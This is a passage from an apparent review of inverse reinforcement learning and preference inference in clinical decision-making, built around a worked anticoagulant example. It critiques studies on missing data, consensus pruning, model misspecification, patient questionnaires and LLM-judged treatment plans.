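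Goals can also change during a patient's stay. A dying patient's team may stop antibiotics and increase morphine when its aim shifts from curing an infection to keeping the patient comfortable. A model with one fixed reward function has to fit both periods with the same aims, so the inferred reward might imply that clinicians see little use for antibiotics in very sick patients.

Records usually pool decisions by many clinicians. If half the past patients saw doctors with *w* = 1 and the other half saw doctors with *w* = 8, all with β = 10, the overall treatment rate would be 87.2%. An analyst who allows any value of *w* but assumes that all the doctors share one value would estimate it at 5.4. With 10,000 patients, the 95% interval would run from about 5.1 to 5.7, which excludes the true value for both groups.

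The form of the reward function can be wrong too. A reward that is linear in blood pressure can't score both very high and very low pressures as worse than normal. *Extracting Clinician's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (Chang, Adam et al., 2022) uses a more flexible model that adds up a separate curve for each measurement. The paper reports that this model's explanations matched several clinical guidelines, while those of the linear model used in earlier work often contradicted them.

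### Information that nobody recorded

Clinicians know things about their patients that are never recorded in the database. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who always choose Treatment A when blood pressure is low and Treatment B when it is high. A quarter of the patients have low blood pressure, but the records omit blood pressure. Ordinary IRL may infer that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were poor, even though every decision was right.

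The Boltzmann model would give a very narrow posterior favoring B. Doctors chose B three times as often as A, so with β = 10 the inferred reward advantage of B is ln(3) / 10, or 0.11. With 10,000 patients, the 95% interval would run from about 0.105 to 0.114. A system that acted on this estimate would give B to everyone, including the quarter of patients who need A.

Benac and colleagues don't try to recover the missing information. They estimate how much of it there would have to be for the clinicians' decisions to look nearly optimal. Each patient stay *n* gets its own set of numbers, *z*ₙ, which stands in for whatever the clinicians knew about that patient and the records leave out. The method then looks for the smallest such numbers that explain the decisions:

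minimise the total size of all the *z*ₙ, subject to (mismatch between the recorded treatments and the best policy given *z*ₙ) ≤ ζ

The threshold ζ sets how closely the policy must match the clinicians. If every *z*ₙ is zero, the method is ordinary IRL. If *z*ₙ instead listed every treatment the patient received, the policy could match every decision. To avoid this, the method uses the smallest values that meet the threshold.

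The size of *z*ₙ means nothing unless its effect on the reward is fixed, since doubling the effect would halve the numbers needed. Benac and colleagues therefore choose a set of reference points among the possible patient measurements and define

reward = shared reward for the state and treatment + Σ (closeness of the state to reference point *k*) × (*z*ₙ for point *k* and this treatment)

They measure size by summing the absolute values in *z*ₙ once per stay, so a single hidden fact that affects twenty decisions counts once.

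In the first phase of fitting, every *z*ₙ is zero and the software finds the shared reward function that best explains the recorded data. In the second, it freezes that reward function and adjusts the *z*ₙ, with penalties that favour few, small nonzero values. Another penalty keeps the policy close to its first-phase version whenever *z*ₙ is zero, so that the software can't improve the match just by copying clinicians more closely.

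The researchers tested the method on three navigation tasks, a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumours, and intensive-care records from MIMIC-IV. In the navigation tasks, the software had access to only an agent's position, while hidden variables determined whether the agent should turn left or right at certain points.

| Task | Information | Match with ordinary IRL | Match after adding *z* | Average size of *z* |
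|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | One turn, one hidden variable | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation | Two turns, one hidden variable | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation | Two turns, two hidden variables | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Chemotherapy | All but one measurement recorded | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Chemotherapy | Time and two measurements recorded | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Chemotherapy | Only time recorded | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
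| Intensive care | Everything in the data | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Only time | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The navigation match rates cover only the places where the agent had to turn. The size of *z* varied sensibly across the navigation tasks, with similar values for the two that had one hidden variable and a larger value for the one that had two. In the chemotherapy simulator, it grew as the researchers hid more information.

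The intensive-care task used 1,684 stays by patients with low blood pressure. Each hour, clinicians gave vasopressors, a dose of fluid, both or neither. Compared with using the time alone, adding weak predictors barely changed the size of *z*, while adding all 14 clinical measurements cut it by more than half. This suggests that *z* depends on how relevant the data are to the decision, not just on the number of columns.

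The match rates are less impressive than they look because the software is scored on the same decisions it is fitted to. With 30 reference points and four treatment options, each stay has 120 adjustable numbers but only about 59 decisions, although the penalties push many of those numbers towards zero. Benac and colleagues' comparison of their roughly 90% with 50–60% for earlier methods on this task is hardly fair. They describe no test on separate stays, used one set of demonstrations per experiment, and give no error bars.

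The method also depends heavily on the assumption that clinicians were nearly optimal. If doctors had given Treatment A to a random quarter of patients by mistake, the method would need the same *z* values as if they had been responding to blood pressure. It treats fatigue, habit and disagreement between clinicians as missing information. Benac and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and say it suits an analyst who trusts the doctors' expertise more than the data collection. But it means the 5.63 left over in the full intensive-care data could reflect unrecorded facts, poor decisions or both.

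The shared reward function may also be distorted, because the first phase fits it to incomplete records. The second phase freezes the function, so it doesn't correct any distortion. In the blood-pressure example, the shared reward would still favour B. The size of *z* is therefore more useful as a warning than as a correction. Benac and colleagues suggest that a large value could prompt a hospital to improve its data collection or treat later analyses with caution.

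### Removing decisions that depart from the consensus

Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, start from nearly the opposite assumption, that treatment which departs far from what peers would do is probably poor treatment. They first infer a reward function from all the records. They then compare the expected reward of each treatment given with that of the treatment the reward function favours, and score each patient's course of care by

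score = exp(−average reward lost per decision)

They remove the lowest-scoring courses, half of them in the main analysis, and infer a new reward function from the rest. The score depends only on the patient's next state, so a treatment that makes the patient worse for an hour and better for a week could count as a mistake.

They applied the method to 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, all from MIMIC-IV. The proportion of courses removed was similar across most demographic groups but differed for Hispanic or Latino patients with sepsis. The effect of the new policy was less even. Among patients with low blood pressure, Black patients stood to gain more reward from consensus treatment than White patients, people on Medicaid more than people on Medicare, and single patients more than married ones. The paper's introduction reports the uneven effect in patients with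 sepsis, but its detailed results and discussion report it in patients with low blood pressure, with no significant differences for sepsis.

Bovenzi and colleagues suggest that sepsis has clearer treatment guidelines, which leave less room for bias, whereas many intensive-care units have no specific protocol for low blood pressure. They interpret the racial difference as a sign of unequal care. That is plausible, but the difference was only 0.0098, with rewards ranging from −1 to 1. White patients also made up 86% of the group with low blood pressure, so the consensus mostly reflects how clinicians treated White patients. If other patients had different, unrecorded medical needs, appropriate care for them could look like a departure from the consensus.

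The study's gains are in inferred reward, and the courses it removed were no more or less likely to end in death in hospital, so it does not show that consensus treatment is better for patients. Bovenzi and colleagues point out that death is only one outcome and that length of stay or return to normal vital signs might be more informative. They also acknowledge that clinicians vary in training, experience and resources, and that a poor first reward function could lead the method to remove good data.

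If most clinicians share a mistake, this method removes the ones who avoided it. In Weisenthal's imaginary community that prescribes statins by cholesterol level alone, it would discard the few doctors who thought about heart attacks. In the blood-pressure example, it would tend to discard the records of patients who correctly received Treatment A, and the remaining records would support B even more strongly.

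Removing unusual decisions also makes the doctors look more reliable than they were. If an analyst removes half of the 573 untreated patients from the 10,000 anticoagulant records, the treatment rate rises to 97.1%. With β still fixed at 10, the best-fitting weight becomes about −2.5, as though doctors valued bleeding. The analyst would need to change the choice model to account for the removed records.

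### How far can a slightly wrong model lead?

Every choice model is wrong to some degree, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a Boltzmann model with the wrong β still yields a reward function that ranks all policies in the same order as the true one.

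The theorem does not contradict the anticoagulant calculation, because it assumes that the analyst sees the doctors' policy in every patient state. Suppose the records also included many patients with a bleeding risk of 0.10. Doctors with *w* = 8 and β = 20 would almost never treat them. An analyst who assumed β = 10 would infer that treatment is worth 0.28 for the original patients and −1.00 for the added ones, when the true values are 0.14 and −0.50. Both estimates are twice the true value, but they have the right sign, so the advice would be correct.

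The analyst would also have to allow the whole reward function to double, to a benefit of 0.60 and a weight of 16. The original calculation fixed the benefit at 0.30 and used no records of high-risk patients, so neither condition of the theorem held.

If the analyst needs only the best policy and not the full ranking, the Boltzmann model tolerates a much wider range of mistakes by doctors, unlike a model that assumes perfect decisions. Skalse and Abate show that the mistakes can follow any pattern as long as doctors choose the best treatments most often in each state and every other treatment at least sometimes. The bed shortage broke this condition because doctors sent fewer than half of the patients to intensive care.

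None of the standard models used in inverse reinforcement learning is guaranteed to infer an accurate reward function if it is wrong about the discount factor or how patients respond to treatment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error with a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies alike and is never more than 1. They prove that however small the mistake, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5, which they describe as very large.

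For example, suppose the analyst thinks a drug causes bleeding in 2% of patients, but the doctors know the true figure is 3%. Adding 1 to any reward function when the patient doesn't bleed, and subtracting 49 when the patient does, changes the average reward at a 2% risk by 0.98 − 0.02 × 49 = 0, so the analyst can't tell whether the reward function includes this change. At a 3% risk, the average reward changes by 0.97 − 0.03 × 49 = −0.50. If the change were 100 times as large, the analyst still couldn't detect it, but it would change the drug's true value by −50.

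Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They prove that when options lie on a continuous scale, as doses do, an arbitrarily small error in the choice model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. But their proof changes the decision-maker's behaviour at exactly the recorded actions, and they think such an error is unlikely in practice.

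The expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most 2/*c* times the error in the choice model if, roughly, people who have come to prefer an option don't switch back as its reward rises further. The constant *c* measures how sharply choices respond to the reward. The bound covers people with false beliefs about the effects of their actions and people who are too short-sighted.

Hong and colleagues tested how the assumed model of behaviour affects the inferred reward, first with simulated agents on small maps and in a spacecraft-landing game, and then with ten people playing the game. The error in the inferred reward fell as the assumed model moved closer to the people's actual behaviour. They did not test medical decisions.

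The bound holds in the anticoagulant example but is too loose to be useful. For weights between 1 and 8, it allows an error of about 17 in the inferred weight, while the actual error was 7. Treatment rates for low-risk patients change little with *w*, so *c* is tiny and even a modest error in the choice model can produce a large error in the weight.

Skalse and Abate criticise two other features of the analysis. It assumes that the data determine a single reward function, which is rarely true. It also measures error by the numerical difference between reward functions, although two functions with tiny values can be numerically close yet rank all policies in opposite orders.

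The two sets of results differ partly because they allow different reward functions. When the reward for each possible next state can take any value, an error about treatment effects can hide an unlimited error in the reward. When only one weight is unknown, the error in that weight is proportional to the error about treatment effects. Because the doctors overestimated the bleeding risk fourfold, the analyst inferred a weight four times too high, and a 10% overestimate would have made it 10% too high. Restricting the candidate reward functions therefore limits the error, but Skalse and Abate warn that the restricted set must still contain the true one.

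### Ways to widen the model

*Human irrationality* (2021) compares the correct model of a person's irrational behaviour with a standard Boltzmann model with β fixed at 10. In its simulations, using the wrong model harmed reward inference far more than differences between kinds of irrationality did. For example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead may head for a nearby reward without noticing a much larger one further away. The Boltzmann model can explain that choice only if the nearby reward is not much smaller than the distant one. A better model of how clinicians decide could therefore help more than a larger set of records.

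The simplest change is to treat β as unknown. Suppose the analyst gives equal prior probability to β = 10 and β = 20, and to each of the three weights. After 10,000 patients, almost all the probability is split evenly between *w* = 1 with β = 10 and *w* = 8 with β = 20, because the analyst can infer only the product of β and the value of treating from the records. Treating the new patient then has an average value of 0.5 × 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.50 = −0.15, so the system withholds the drug. But if the prior had allowed only 5, 10 and 15 for β, the posterior would again have put nearly all its probability on *w* = 1. A prior over β also doesn't account for protocols, bed shortages or missing information.

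Another approach is to model what clinicians believe as well as what they want. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) describe a decision-maker by two rules. One turns observations into beliefs about the patient, possibly with a bias, and the other turns beliefs into treatments. The analyst fixes some features of these rules, such as the reward function, and infers others, such as how biased the beliefs are. Jarrett and colleagues want to use this method to answer questions like "How aggressive does this clinician seem?", which can't be answered from a reward function alone.

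Doctors' decisions alone can't determine both *w* and their belief about bleeding risk, so the analyst must fix one of them. In the anticoagulant example with β = 10, a treatment rate of 80.2% implies *w* = 8 if the analyst assumes that the doctors believe the risk is 2%. If the analyst instead fixes *w* at 2, the same rate implies that they believe the risk is 8%. A survey asking doctors how often they expect the drug to cause bleeding could help to decide between these two explanations.

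A hierarchical model of records from many clinicians gives each doctor a separate weight and assumes that the weights come from a common distribution, such as a normal distribution with an unknown mean and spread. Estimates for doctors with few patients stay close to the average, while estimates for doctors with many patients depend mostly on their own decisions. Benac and colleagues cite related methods that sort behaviour into several groups with different reward functions.

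If the records identify who made each decision, a hierarchical model would avoid the misleading estimate of 5.4 for the two groups of doctors who treated 94.3% and 80.2% of their patients. It could still attribute the difference between the groups to the wrong cause. With β = 10 for everyone, the rates imply weights of 1 and 8. But all the doctors might have *w* = 8, with β = 20 in the first group and β = 10 in the second, which would produce the same rates. The two groups would then have the same aims, and the first would be more consistent in acting on them.

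Analysts can also keep the model and calculate how wrong each assumption would have to be to change the advice. Economists and statisticians have long used this kind of sensitivity analysis for factors missing from their data. If *w* can take any value, a treatment rate of 94.3% implies *w* = 15 − 140/β. Treating the new patient is then worth 14/β − 1.2, which is positive only if β is below about 11.7. The table gives similar thresholds for two other assumptions, each changed on its own.

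| Assumption | Value the analyst used | Advice reverses if the true value is |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality parameter β | 10 | above 11.7 |
| Share of past patients treated automatically by protocol | 0% | above 31% |
| Bleeding risk that doctors believed past patients faced | 2% | below 0.7% |

Smaller errors are enough to reverse the advice when they occur together. If β is 11, for example, this happens once protocols account for about 14% of the past patients. These thresholds don't show how likely any of the errors are, but a clinician who knows that the hospital had an anticoagulant protocol in those years could see at once that the recommendation is unsafe.

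## What can patients' preferences, clinical notes and expert ratings add?

The analyst could not tell from ten thousand prescriptions whether doctors worried little about bleeding or were more reliable than assumed. Other evidence can help, such as a patient's answers to a questionnaire, a clinician's notes or an expert's rating of a treatment plan. Just as prescriptions need a choice model, each of these sources needs its own assumption about how the evidence depends on the reward function. If that assumption is wrong, the posterior can again be concentrated on the wrong reward functions. The sources can also describe different people's aims.

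### Whose weight on bleeding?

A prescription may reflect what the doctor cares about, what the patient wants, or what the doctor thinks the patient wants. Suppose 70% of patients give bleeding a weight of 1 and 30% give it a weight of 8. A doctor who never asks them might act on the average, 3.1. If the bleeding risk is 0.10, treatment then seems to be worth 0.30 − (3.1 × 0.10) = −0.01, so she treats nobody if she always picks the better option by that weight.

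A system that learned the doctor's weight exactly would also withhold the drug from everyone. Asking patients first, and treating only those with a weight of 1, would be worth 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.14 per patient. Even an extremely narrow posterior for the doctor's weight would not indicate how much her patients differ.

### Inferring patients' preferences without asking them

Luckett, Laber and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes*, try to recover patients' preferences from clinicians' decisions. They assume that clinicians aim for what is best by each patient's own standards and partly succeed. Their main method covers a single choice between two treatments, with two outcomes, *Y* and *Z*, for which higher scores are better. It has five steps:

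1. Use regression to estimate each patient's expected *Y* and *Z* under each treatment.
2. Give each patient a weight that depends on recorded characteristics *x*, such as age: ω(*x*) = expit(*x*·θ), where expit(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)) keeps the weight between 0 and 1. The value of a treatment is ω(*x*) × expected *Y* + (1 − ω(*x*)) × expected *Z*.
3. For each candidate θ, find the better treatment for every patient.
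4. Assume that the clinician gives a patient the better treatment with probability expit(*x*·κ).
5. Choose the θ and κ that make the recorded treatments most probable.

Luckett and colleagues write β for κ, but κ is a list of coefficients, one for each characteristic, and not the rationality parameter. The quantity they maximise is

L(θ, κ) = product over patients of: expit(*x*·κ) if the patient received the treatment that θ favours, and 1 − expit(*x*·κ) if not

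They call it a pseudo-likelihood because the better treatment in step 3 comes from estimated outcomes instead of the true expected ones.

Under the Boltzmann model, doctors make more mistakes when a decision is close. In the model considered here, the chance of a mistake depends on the patient's characteristics but not on how much better one treatment is. If *Y* is avoiding a clot and *Z* is avoiding a bleed, the weights of 1, 2 and 8 on bleeding in the anticoagulant example correspond to ω = 1/2, 1/3 and 1/9. Treating is the better option for the past patients under all three weights, so the records are equally probable under each. Each weight therefore keeps its prior probability of one third, however many patients the records include. With the same data and the wrong β, the Boltzmann model assigned almost all the probability to the wrong weight.

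Doctors' choices help distinguish between possible weights on bleeding only for patients whose best treatment depends on the weight. With a benefit of 0.30 and a weight of 8, treatment is better only if the bleeding risk is below 0.0375. The limits for weights of 2 and 1 are 0.15 and 0.30. Suppose doctors choose the better option 80% of the time and treat two out of ten patients whose bleeding risk is 0.10. The odds for *w* = 8 against either other weight then rise by a factor of (0.8/0.2)^6, or 4,096. The odds between *w* = 1 and *w* = 2 don't change, because treating these patients is better under both weights.

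Luckett and colleagues prove, by a similar argument, that unlimited data would identify both θ and κ under certain conditions. We can learn how reliable clinicians are from patients for whom two candidate values of θ favor the same treatment, then use the remaining patients to determine which candidate is right. The formula for reliability must therefore hold for both groups. A simpler condition can replace the paper's technical ones: for every patient, clinicians must be more likely to choose the better treatment than the worse one. This excludes a doctor who systematically gives patients the worse treatment.

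The method also requires that every patient had some chance of receiving either treatment, and that the records include everything that affected both treatment and outcome. It lets preferences vary only with recorded characteristics, so if a patient tells her doctor that she dreads bleeding and nobody writes it down, she gets the same ω as everyone else with the same recorded characteristics.

In simulations with a true weight of 0.25, clinicians' reliability mattered as much as the number of patients. When clinicians gave the better treatment 80% of the time, estimates from 100 patients averaged 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.05. At 60%, estimates from 100 patients averaged 0.34, with a standard deviation of 0.24, and the standard deviation was still 0.08 with 500 patients.

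The software searches for θ by taking a random walk through possible values, much as PolicyWalk does, but keeps only the value with the highest pseudo-likelihood. This gives a point estimate, with standard errors from simulated repetitions of the analysis. An earlier version of the paper with the same title, by Luckett, Laber and Kosorok (2017), suggested a Bayesian approach as future work.

### Antidepressants for bipolar disorder

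Luckett, Laber and colleagues applied the method to data from an American study, the Systematic Treatment Enhancement Program for Bipolar Disorder (STEP-BD). Antidepressants may relieve a patient's depression but can also set off mania, so clinicians have to weigh the benefit against the risk. The analysis used the part of the study in which clinicians chose treatments themselves, because randomly assigned treatments don't reflect anyone's aims.

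In the table, the weight (ω) is the share of the total weight placed on depression rather than mania. Lower symptom scores are better. Where the weight or reliability varies between patients, the table shows the average.

| What varies between patients | Weight on depression | Chance of the better treatment | Depression score | Mania score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.039 | 0.431 | 2.336 | 0.857 | 1.8% |
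| Clinicians' reliability | 0.039 | 0.440 | 2.324 | 0.838 | 3.9% |
| Reliability and preferences | 0.334 | 0.448 | 2.321 | 0.804 | 8.3% |
| Clinicians' own decisions | – | – | 2.480 | 0.868 | 0% |

A weight of 0.039 makes a point of mania count about 25 times as much as a point of depression. Letting preferences vary cuts the average ratio to about two. The last column scores each policy by its own inferred weights, but this explains little of the gain. With the weight fixed at 0.039, the third policy would still improve on clinicians' decisions by about 7.3%. All three policies lower both symptom scores, so they would score better than usual care under any weight between 0 and 1. The improvements are therefore not evidence that the inferred weights match what patients want.

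The second column is more worrying. The method assumes that clinicians roughly pursue patients' aims, yet by its estimates clinicians gave the better treatment less than half the time. The paper's main text does not discuss this.

The formula shows how it can happen. In the simplest model, where nothing varies, the best estimate of clinicians' reliability for any candidate weight is the share of patients, *m*, who received the treatment that the weight favours. The log pseudo-likelihood per patient is then

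*m* ln *m* + (1 − *m*) ln(1 − *m*)

This is lowest at *m* = 0.5 and rises equally in both directions, so 43.1% agreement scores the same as 56.9%. If the software followed the printed method, it chose 0.039 because clinicians followed that weight's recommendations less often than those of any other weight it tried. No other weight can have had agreement above 56.9%, or the software would have chosen it instead. Requiring reliability above 50% would have ruled out this result and probably produced a different weight.

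The low reliability could also arise because the regressions are wrong about which treatment was better, or because clinicians responded to facts missing from the records. In either case, the weight is hard to interpret as a preference.

The estimates of the coefficients in θ are also imprecise. Multiplying their standard errors by 1.96 gives rough 95% intervals, though the paper's theory doesn't guarantee that the estimates are normally distributed. All six intervals include zero. The coefficient for medical insurance is 4.26 (−2.1 to 10.6), and the one for a history of substance abuse is −1.67 (−7.0 to 3.7). For a patient whose characteristics are all coded as zero, the interval for the weight on depression runs from about 0.03 to above 0.99.

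Even so, a test of whether preferences vary at all gave a p-value below 0.001. Estimates that are uncertain individually can together show that not all of them are zero, and in simulations the test gave false positives at most 0.4% of the time, against an intended 5%. The simulated clinicians, though, gave a typical patient the better treatment about 92% of the time. The test also can't show whose preferences vary. If insured patients appear to care more about depression, that may be because clinicians thought these patients could afford the drugs.

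The estimates depended on how the data were analysed. In 2017, Luckett and colleagues reported a fixed weight of 0.115 and an average varying weight of 0.173. They used only age and substance abuse as patient characteristics, but other details changed too, so it is unclear why the figures changed. A second analysis in 2021 compared depression with side effects such as tremor and headache. The weight on depression was 0.601 with constant reliability and 0.100 with varying reliability, though the two policies had almost the same average outcomes (2.377 and 2.384 for depression, 0.156 and 0.159 for side effects). As with the anticoagulant, changing the assumption about clinicians' mistakes changed the estimate of their aims.

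### Asking patients directly

Questionnaires avoid the need to infer patients' preferences from what doctors do. Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and colleagues treated a patient's utility function, which scores how good each outcome is for the patient, as uncertain. In 2000, they proposed learning a prior from other people's utilities and updating it with the patient's answers. In 2001, they instead updated such a distribution with observed decisions, which is close to what Bayesian IRL does.

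Suppose the new anticoagulant patient reads the statement "I would rather risk a clot than a bleed." The chance that the patient agrees depends on their reward weight, as the table shows. The starting probabilities come from the ten past patients.

| Weight *w* | Before the answer | Chance of agreeing | After agreeing | After disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.347 | 0.2 | 0.147 | 0.524 |
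| 2 | 0.373 | 0.4 | 0.317 | 0.423 |
| 8 | 0.280 | 0.9 | 0.535 | 0.053 |
| Expected value of treating | −0.033 | | −0.207 | 0.121 |

A single answer settles a decision that was nearly balanced. Using the doctors' records as a starting point assumes that this patient's weight resembles theirs, but starting from equal probabilities leads to the same advice, with values of −0.247 after agreement and 0.113 after disagreement.

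Asking the doctors the same question could also distinguish between explanations when their prescriptions can't. Suppose *w* = 1 with β = 10 and *w* = 8 with β = 20 each have a 50% probability. If the doctors disagree with the statement, the probability of *w* = 1 rises to 89%.

These results depend on how likely patients are to agree given their preferences, which is a choice model for questionnaires. Some people agree with almost anything. If half of all patients did so regardless of their preferences, agreement would raise the probability of *w* = 8 only from 0.28 to 0.36, and an analyst who didn't know this would be too confident. Patients may also answer differently after experiencing a side effect.

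*Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL) to Estimate the Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regime* (Zhong and Wang, 2026) extends a method by Butler and colleagues that infers preferences from yes-or-no survey answers and picks one of two treatments. APP-RL allows more treatments, more possible answers and several stages of treatment, with a new questionnaire at each stage. Zhong and Wang imagine a student with epilepsy who accepts a higher risk of seizures and gives up driving to keep a clear head for classes. After moving to the suburbs, the same person may prefer a stronger drug.

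APP-RL represents a patient's preference by a hidden number *H*. For a yes-or-no question *l*, the model is

P(yes to question *l* | *H* = *h*) = expit(*a*ₗ + *b*ₗ*h*)

where *b*ₗ measures how strongly the answer depends on the preference. The software alternates between estimating these coefficients and sampling each patient's posterior for *H*. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns *H* into a weight between 0 and 1. For a single stage, the estimated value of a treatment is

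E[Φ(*H*) | answers, characteristics] × expected efficacy + (1 − E[Φ(*H*) | answers, characteristics]) × expected side-effect score

The E is an average over the posterior, so the formula uses only the mean weight. A patient whose weight on efficacy is known to be 0.5 gets the same value as one whose weight is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Zhong and Wang can average preferences and outcomes separately because they assume the two are independent given answers and characteristics. The mean is enough for a risk-neutral system that must decide immediately.

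The algorithm departs slightly from this formula because it calculates the weight from an estimated preference, Φ(*ĥ*). Averaging *H* and then applying Φ gives a different weight from averaging Φ(*H*). If a patient's posterior for *H* is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the weight at the mean is 0.84, but the mean weight is 0.76. A drug that raises efficacy by 1 and worsens the side-effect score by 4 is worth about 0.21 with the first weight and −0.20 with the second. Uncertainty about *H* therefore changes the drug's average value, and using a point estimate for *H* reverses the advice.

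Zhong and Wang tested APP-RL only in simulations. With one stage and two treatments, it chose the best treatment for 87.1% of patients in samples of 300 and 96.6% in samples of 1,000, compared with 70.6% and 77.3% for Butler and colleagues' method. The comparison favoured APP-RL because the true rule was a small decision tree and APP-RL learns decision trees, while the other method used linear models.

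The simulations also don't show that the advice adapts to individual preferences. Zhong and Wang generated the outcomes so that the best treatment depended only on patient characteristics and was better by a fixed amount whatever the patient preferred. The finished tree also assigns treatments by characteristics, so two patients with the same characteristics who gave opposite answers about their preferences would get the same recommendation, although their answers helped to train the tree.

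### When patients and doctors disagree

If patients and doctors want different things, someone has to decide how much each counts, because more data from both will not produce a single correct weight. Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, make this choice an explicit number, alpha. Their software scores two descriptions of a case, one from a community's perspective and one from a physician's, and combines the scores using alpha to predict a clinical outcome. It learns alpha from feedback.

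Templin and colleagues simulated plentiful but noisy community feedback and scarce, biased physician feedback. Alpha shifted towards physicians as community feedback became noisier, and towards the community as physician feedback became more biased. This is sensible if both groups are trying to report the same fact. It is harder to defend if their values differ, because people who express their preferences less consistently would then have less influence over their own care.

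PiPrO also uses one alpha for everyone. If a doctor's weight on bleeding is 2 and a patient's is 8, an equal mix gives 5, which is neither person's view. A distribution that kept the two weights separate would at least show the disagreement. Templin and colleagues list LUQ-Learning as a related method. It draws patients' preference weights from a posterior, but they note that it does not model conflicts between patients and clinicians.

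### Learning a reward from discharge summaries

Clinical notes describe how a patient's treatment went, which prescriptions alone do not. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* uses MIMIC-IV discharge summaries for 25,370 intensive-care stays. A large language model scores the patient's course in each summary from 1 (death after a rapid and possibly preventable decline) to 5 (survival with a good recovery). It also rates how relevant the summary is to sepsis treatment.

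The next step is to compare pairs of patients with different scores. A neural network gives a reward to each four-hour period, based on the patient's state and treatment, and the total for a stay is *R*. The Bradley–Terry model gives the chance that stay *i* is better than stay *j*:

P(*i* better than *j*) = exp(*R*ᵢ) / (exp(*R*ᵢ) + exp(*R*ⱼ))

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options, so a stay whose total is 2 points higher should rank higher in about 88% of comparisons. Unlike IRL, the method doesn't assume that clinicians chose well, because it compares how patients fared instead of explaining clinicians' treatment choices.

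Training weights each pair by the difference in scores multiplied by both relevance ratings. A pair with scores of 5 and 2 and relevance ratings of 0.9 and 0.8 has a weight of 3 × 0.72 = 2.16, while one with scores of 4 and 3 and two ratings of 0.5 has a weight of 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. Vague or irrelevant summaries have less influence as a result. But the ratings don't provide error bars on the final reward, because the study trains a single network that outputs one number for each state and treatment.

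The 80% of stays used for training could form more than 200 million pairs for comparison, before leaving out those with equal scores. These pairs are not independent, since one badly scored summary affects every pair it belongs to, and a posterior that treated them as independent would be far too narrow. The study limits the number of pairs, although it does so to keep training stable.

The summaries also introduce errors. Clinicians write them after they know how the stay ended, so a good decision followed by a death may look worse than it was. Each score covers up to 72 hours of treatment, so it can't show which dose helped. To check the language model's scoring, three clinicians independently scored 150 summaries. Their agreement with the model is a useful test of how it reads the notes, but the notes themselves can still be misleading.

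In estimates from past records, the resulting policies were associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock than policies trained on simpler outcomes, with similar mortality. This suggests that notes can help distinguish survivors who did well from those who did badly, which a reward based on survival alone cannot do.

### Scoring a plan against the clinician's

Experts can also rate a plan directly, or their own documented plan can serve as the standard. In *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026) used records of 950 patients at the University of California, San Francisco. Their software starts with a one-line summary of a patient, requests more information, and then recommends a first treatment. A separate model evaluates the result against the oncologist's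 documented plan and reasoning, which the software does not receive.

The judge gives 0 to 5 points each for gathering information, choosing the treatment, and reasoning. The reward is the total divided by 15, minus 0.2 if the software makes a malformed request and 0.4 if it never recommends a treatment. Weighting the three parts equally is a choice about what matters. Scores of 5, 1 and 3 give the same reward, 0.6, as scores of 1, 5 and 3, although only the second plan has the right treatment. One of Chen and colleagues' two training methods compares the scores for each part separately across several attempts at the same case, so it can distinguish these plans.

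With that method, a small language model scored 79.6% higher than before training and 18.8% higher than GPT-5.2, a larger general-purpose model that OpenAI has since superseded. The scores measure agreement with documented practice, not patient outcomes. A patient's wishes affect the scores only to the extent that they shaped the oncologist's plan.

Chen and colleagues recognise that several plans may be defensible for the same patient, so the judge can give substantial credit to a clinically equivalent alternative. This is better than marking every departure as an error, but the score doesn't measure uncertainty. A score of 3 could reflect confidence that a plan is mediocre, or uncertainty about whether it is excellent or poor. A distribution over scores would distinguish these cases.

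### Several reward models instead of one

Developers of language models often train a reward model, a network that learns to score answers from people's comparisons of them. An ensemble is a set of reward models trained separately, for example from different random starting points or on different samples of the comparisons. Five models might score one treatment plan 0.7, 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.75, and another 1.2, 0.3, 1.1, 0.4 and 1.0. The second plan has a slightly higher average, 0.80 compared with 0.75, but its scores differ much more from model to model.

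A Bayesian reward model instead uses a probability distribution over the network's parameters. Doing this for the whole network takes a lot of computation, so a common shortcut is to fix most of the network and put a distribution only on its final layer. This takes much less computation than training many models, but it leaves out uncertainty about what the fixed layers learned.

Either approach could replace the single reward network in the sepsis study, and several judges could replace the one in the colon-cancer study. The spread in their estimates would be most useful for patients or plans unlike those in the training data, where separately trained networks can disagree. It would be much less useful for detecting errors that all the models share, such as those caused by clinicians habitually describing some patients' recoveries more favourably than others'.

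The anticoagulant records show how large a shared error can be. The doctors of the 10,000 past patients had *w* = 8 and β = 20. If an analyst assumed β = 10 and fit many models, each to a different random resample of the records, nearly all of them would put the weight between about 0.6 and 1.4. The models would agree closely because they all rely on the same wrong β.

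## How should a system act on what it does not know?

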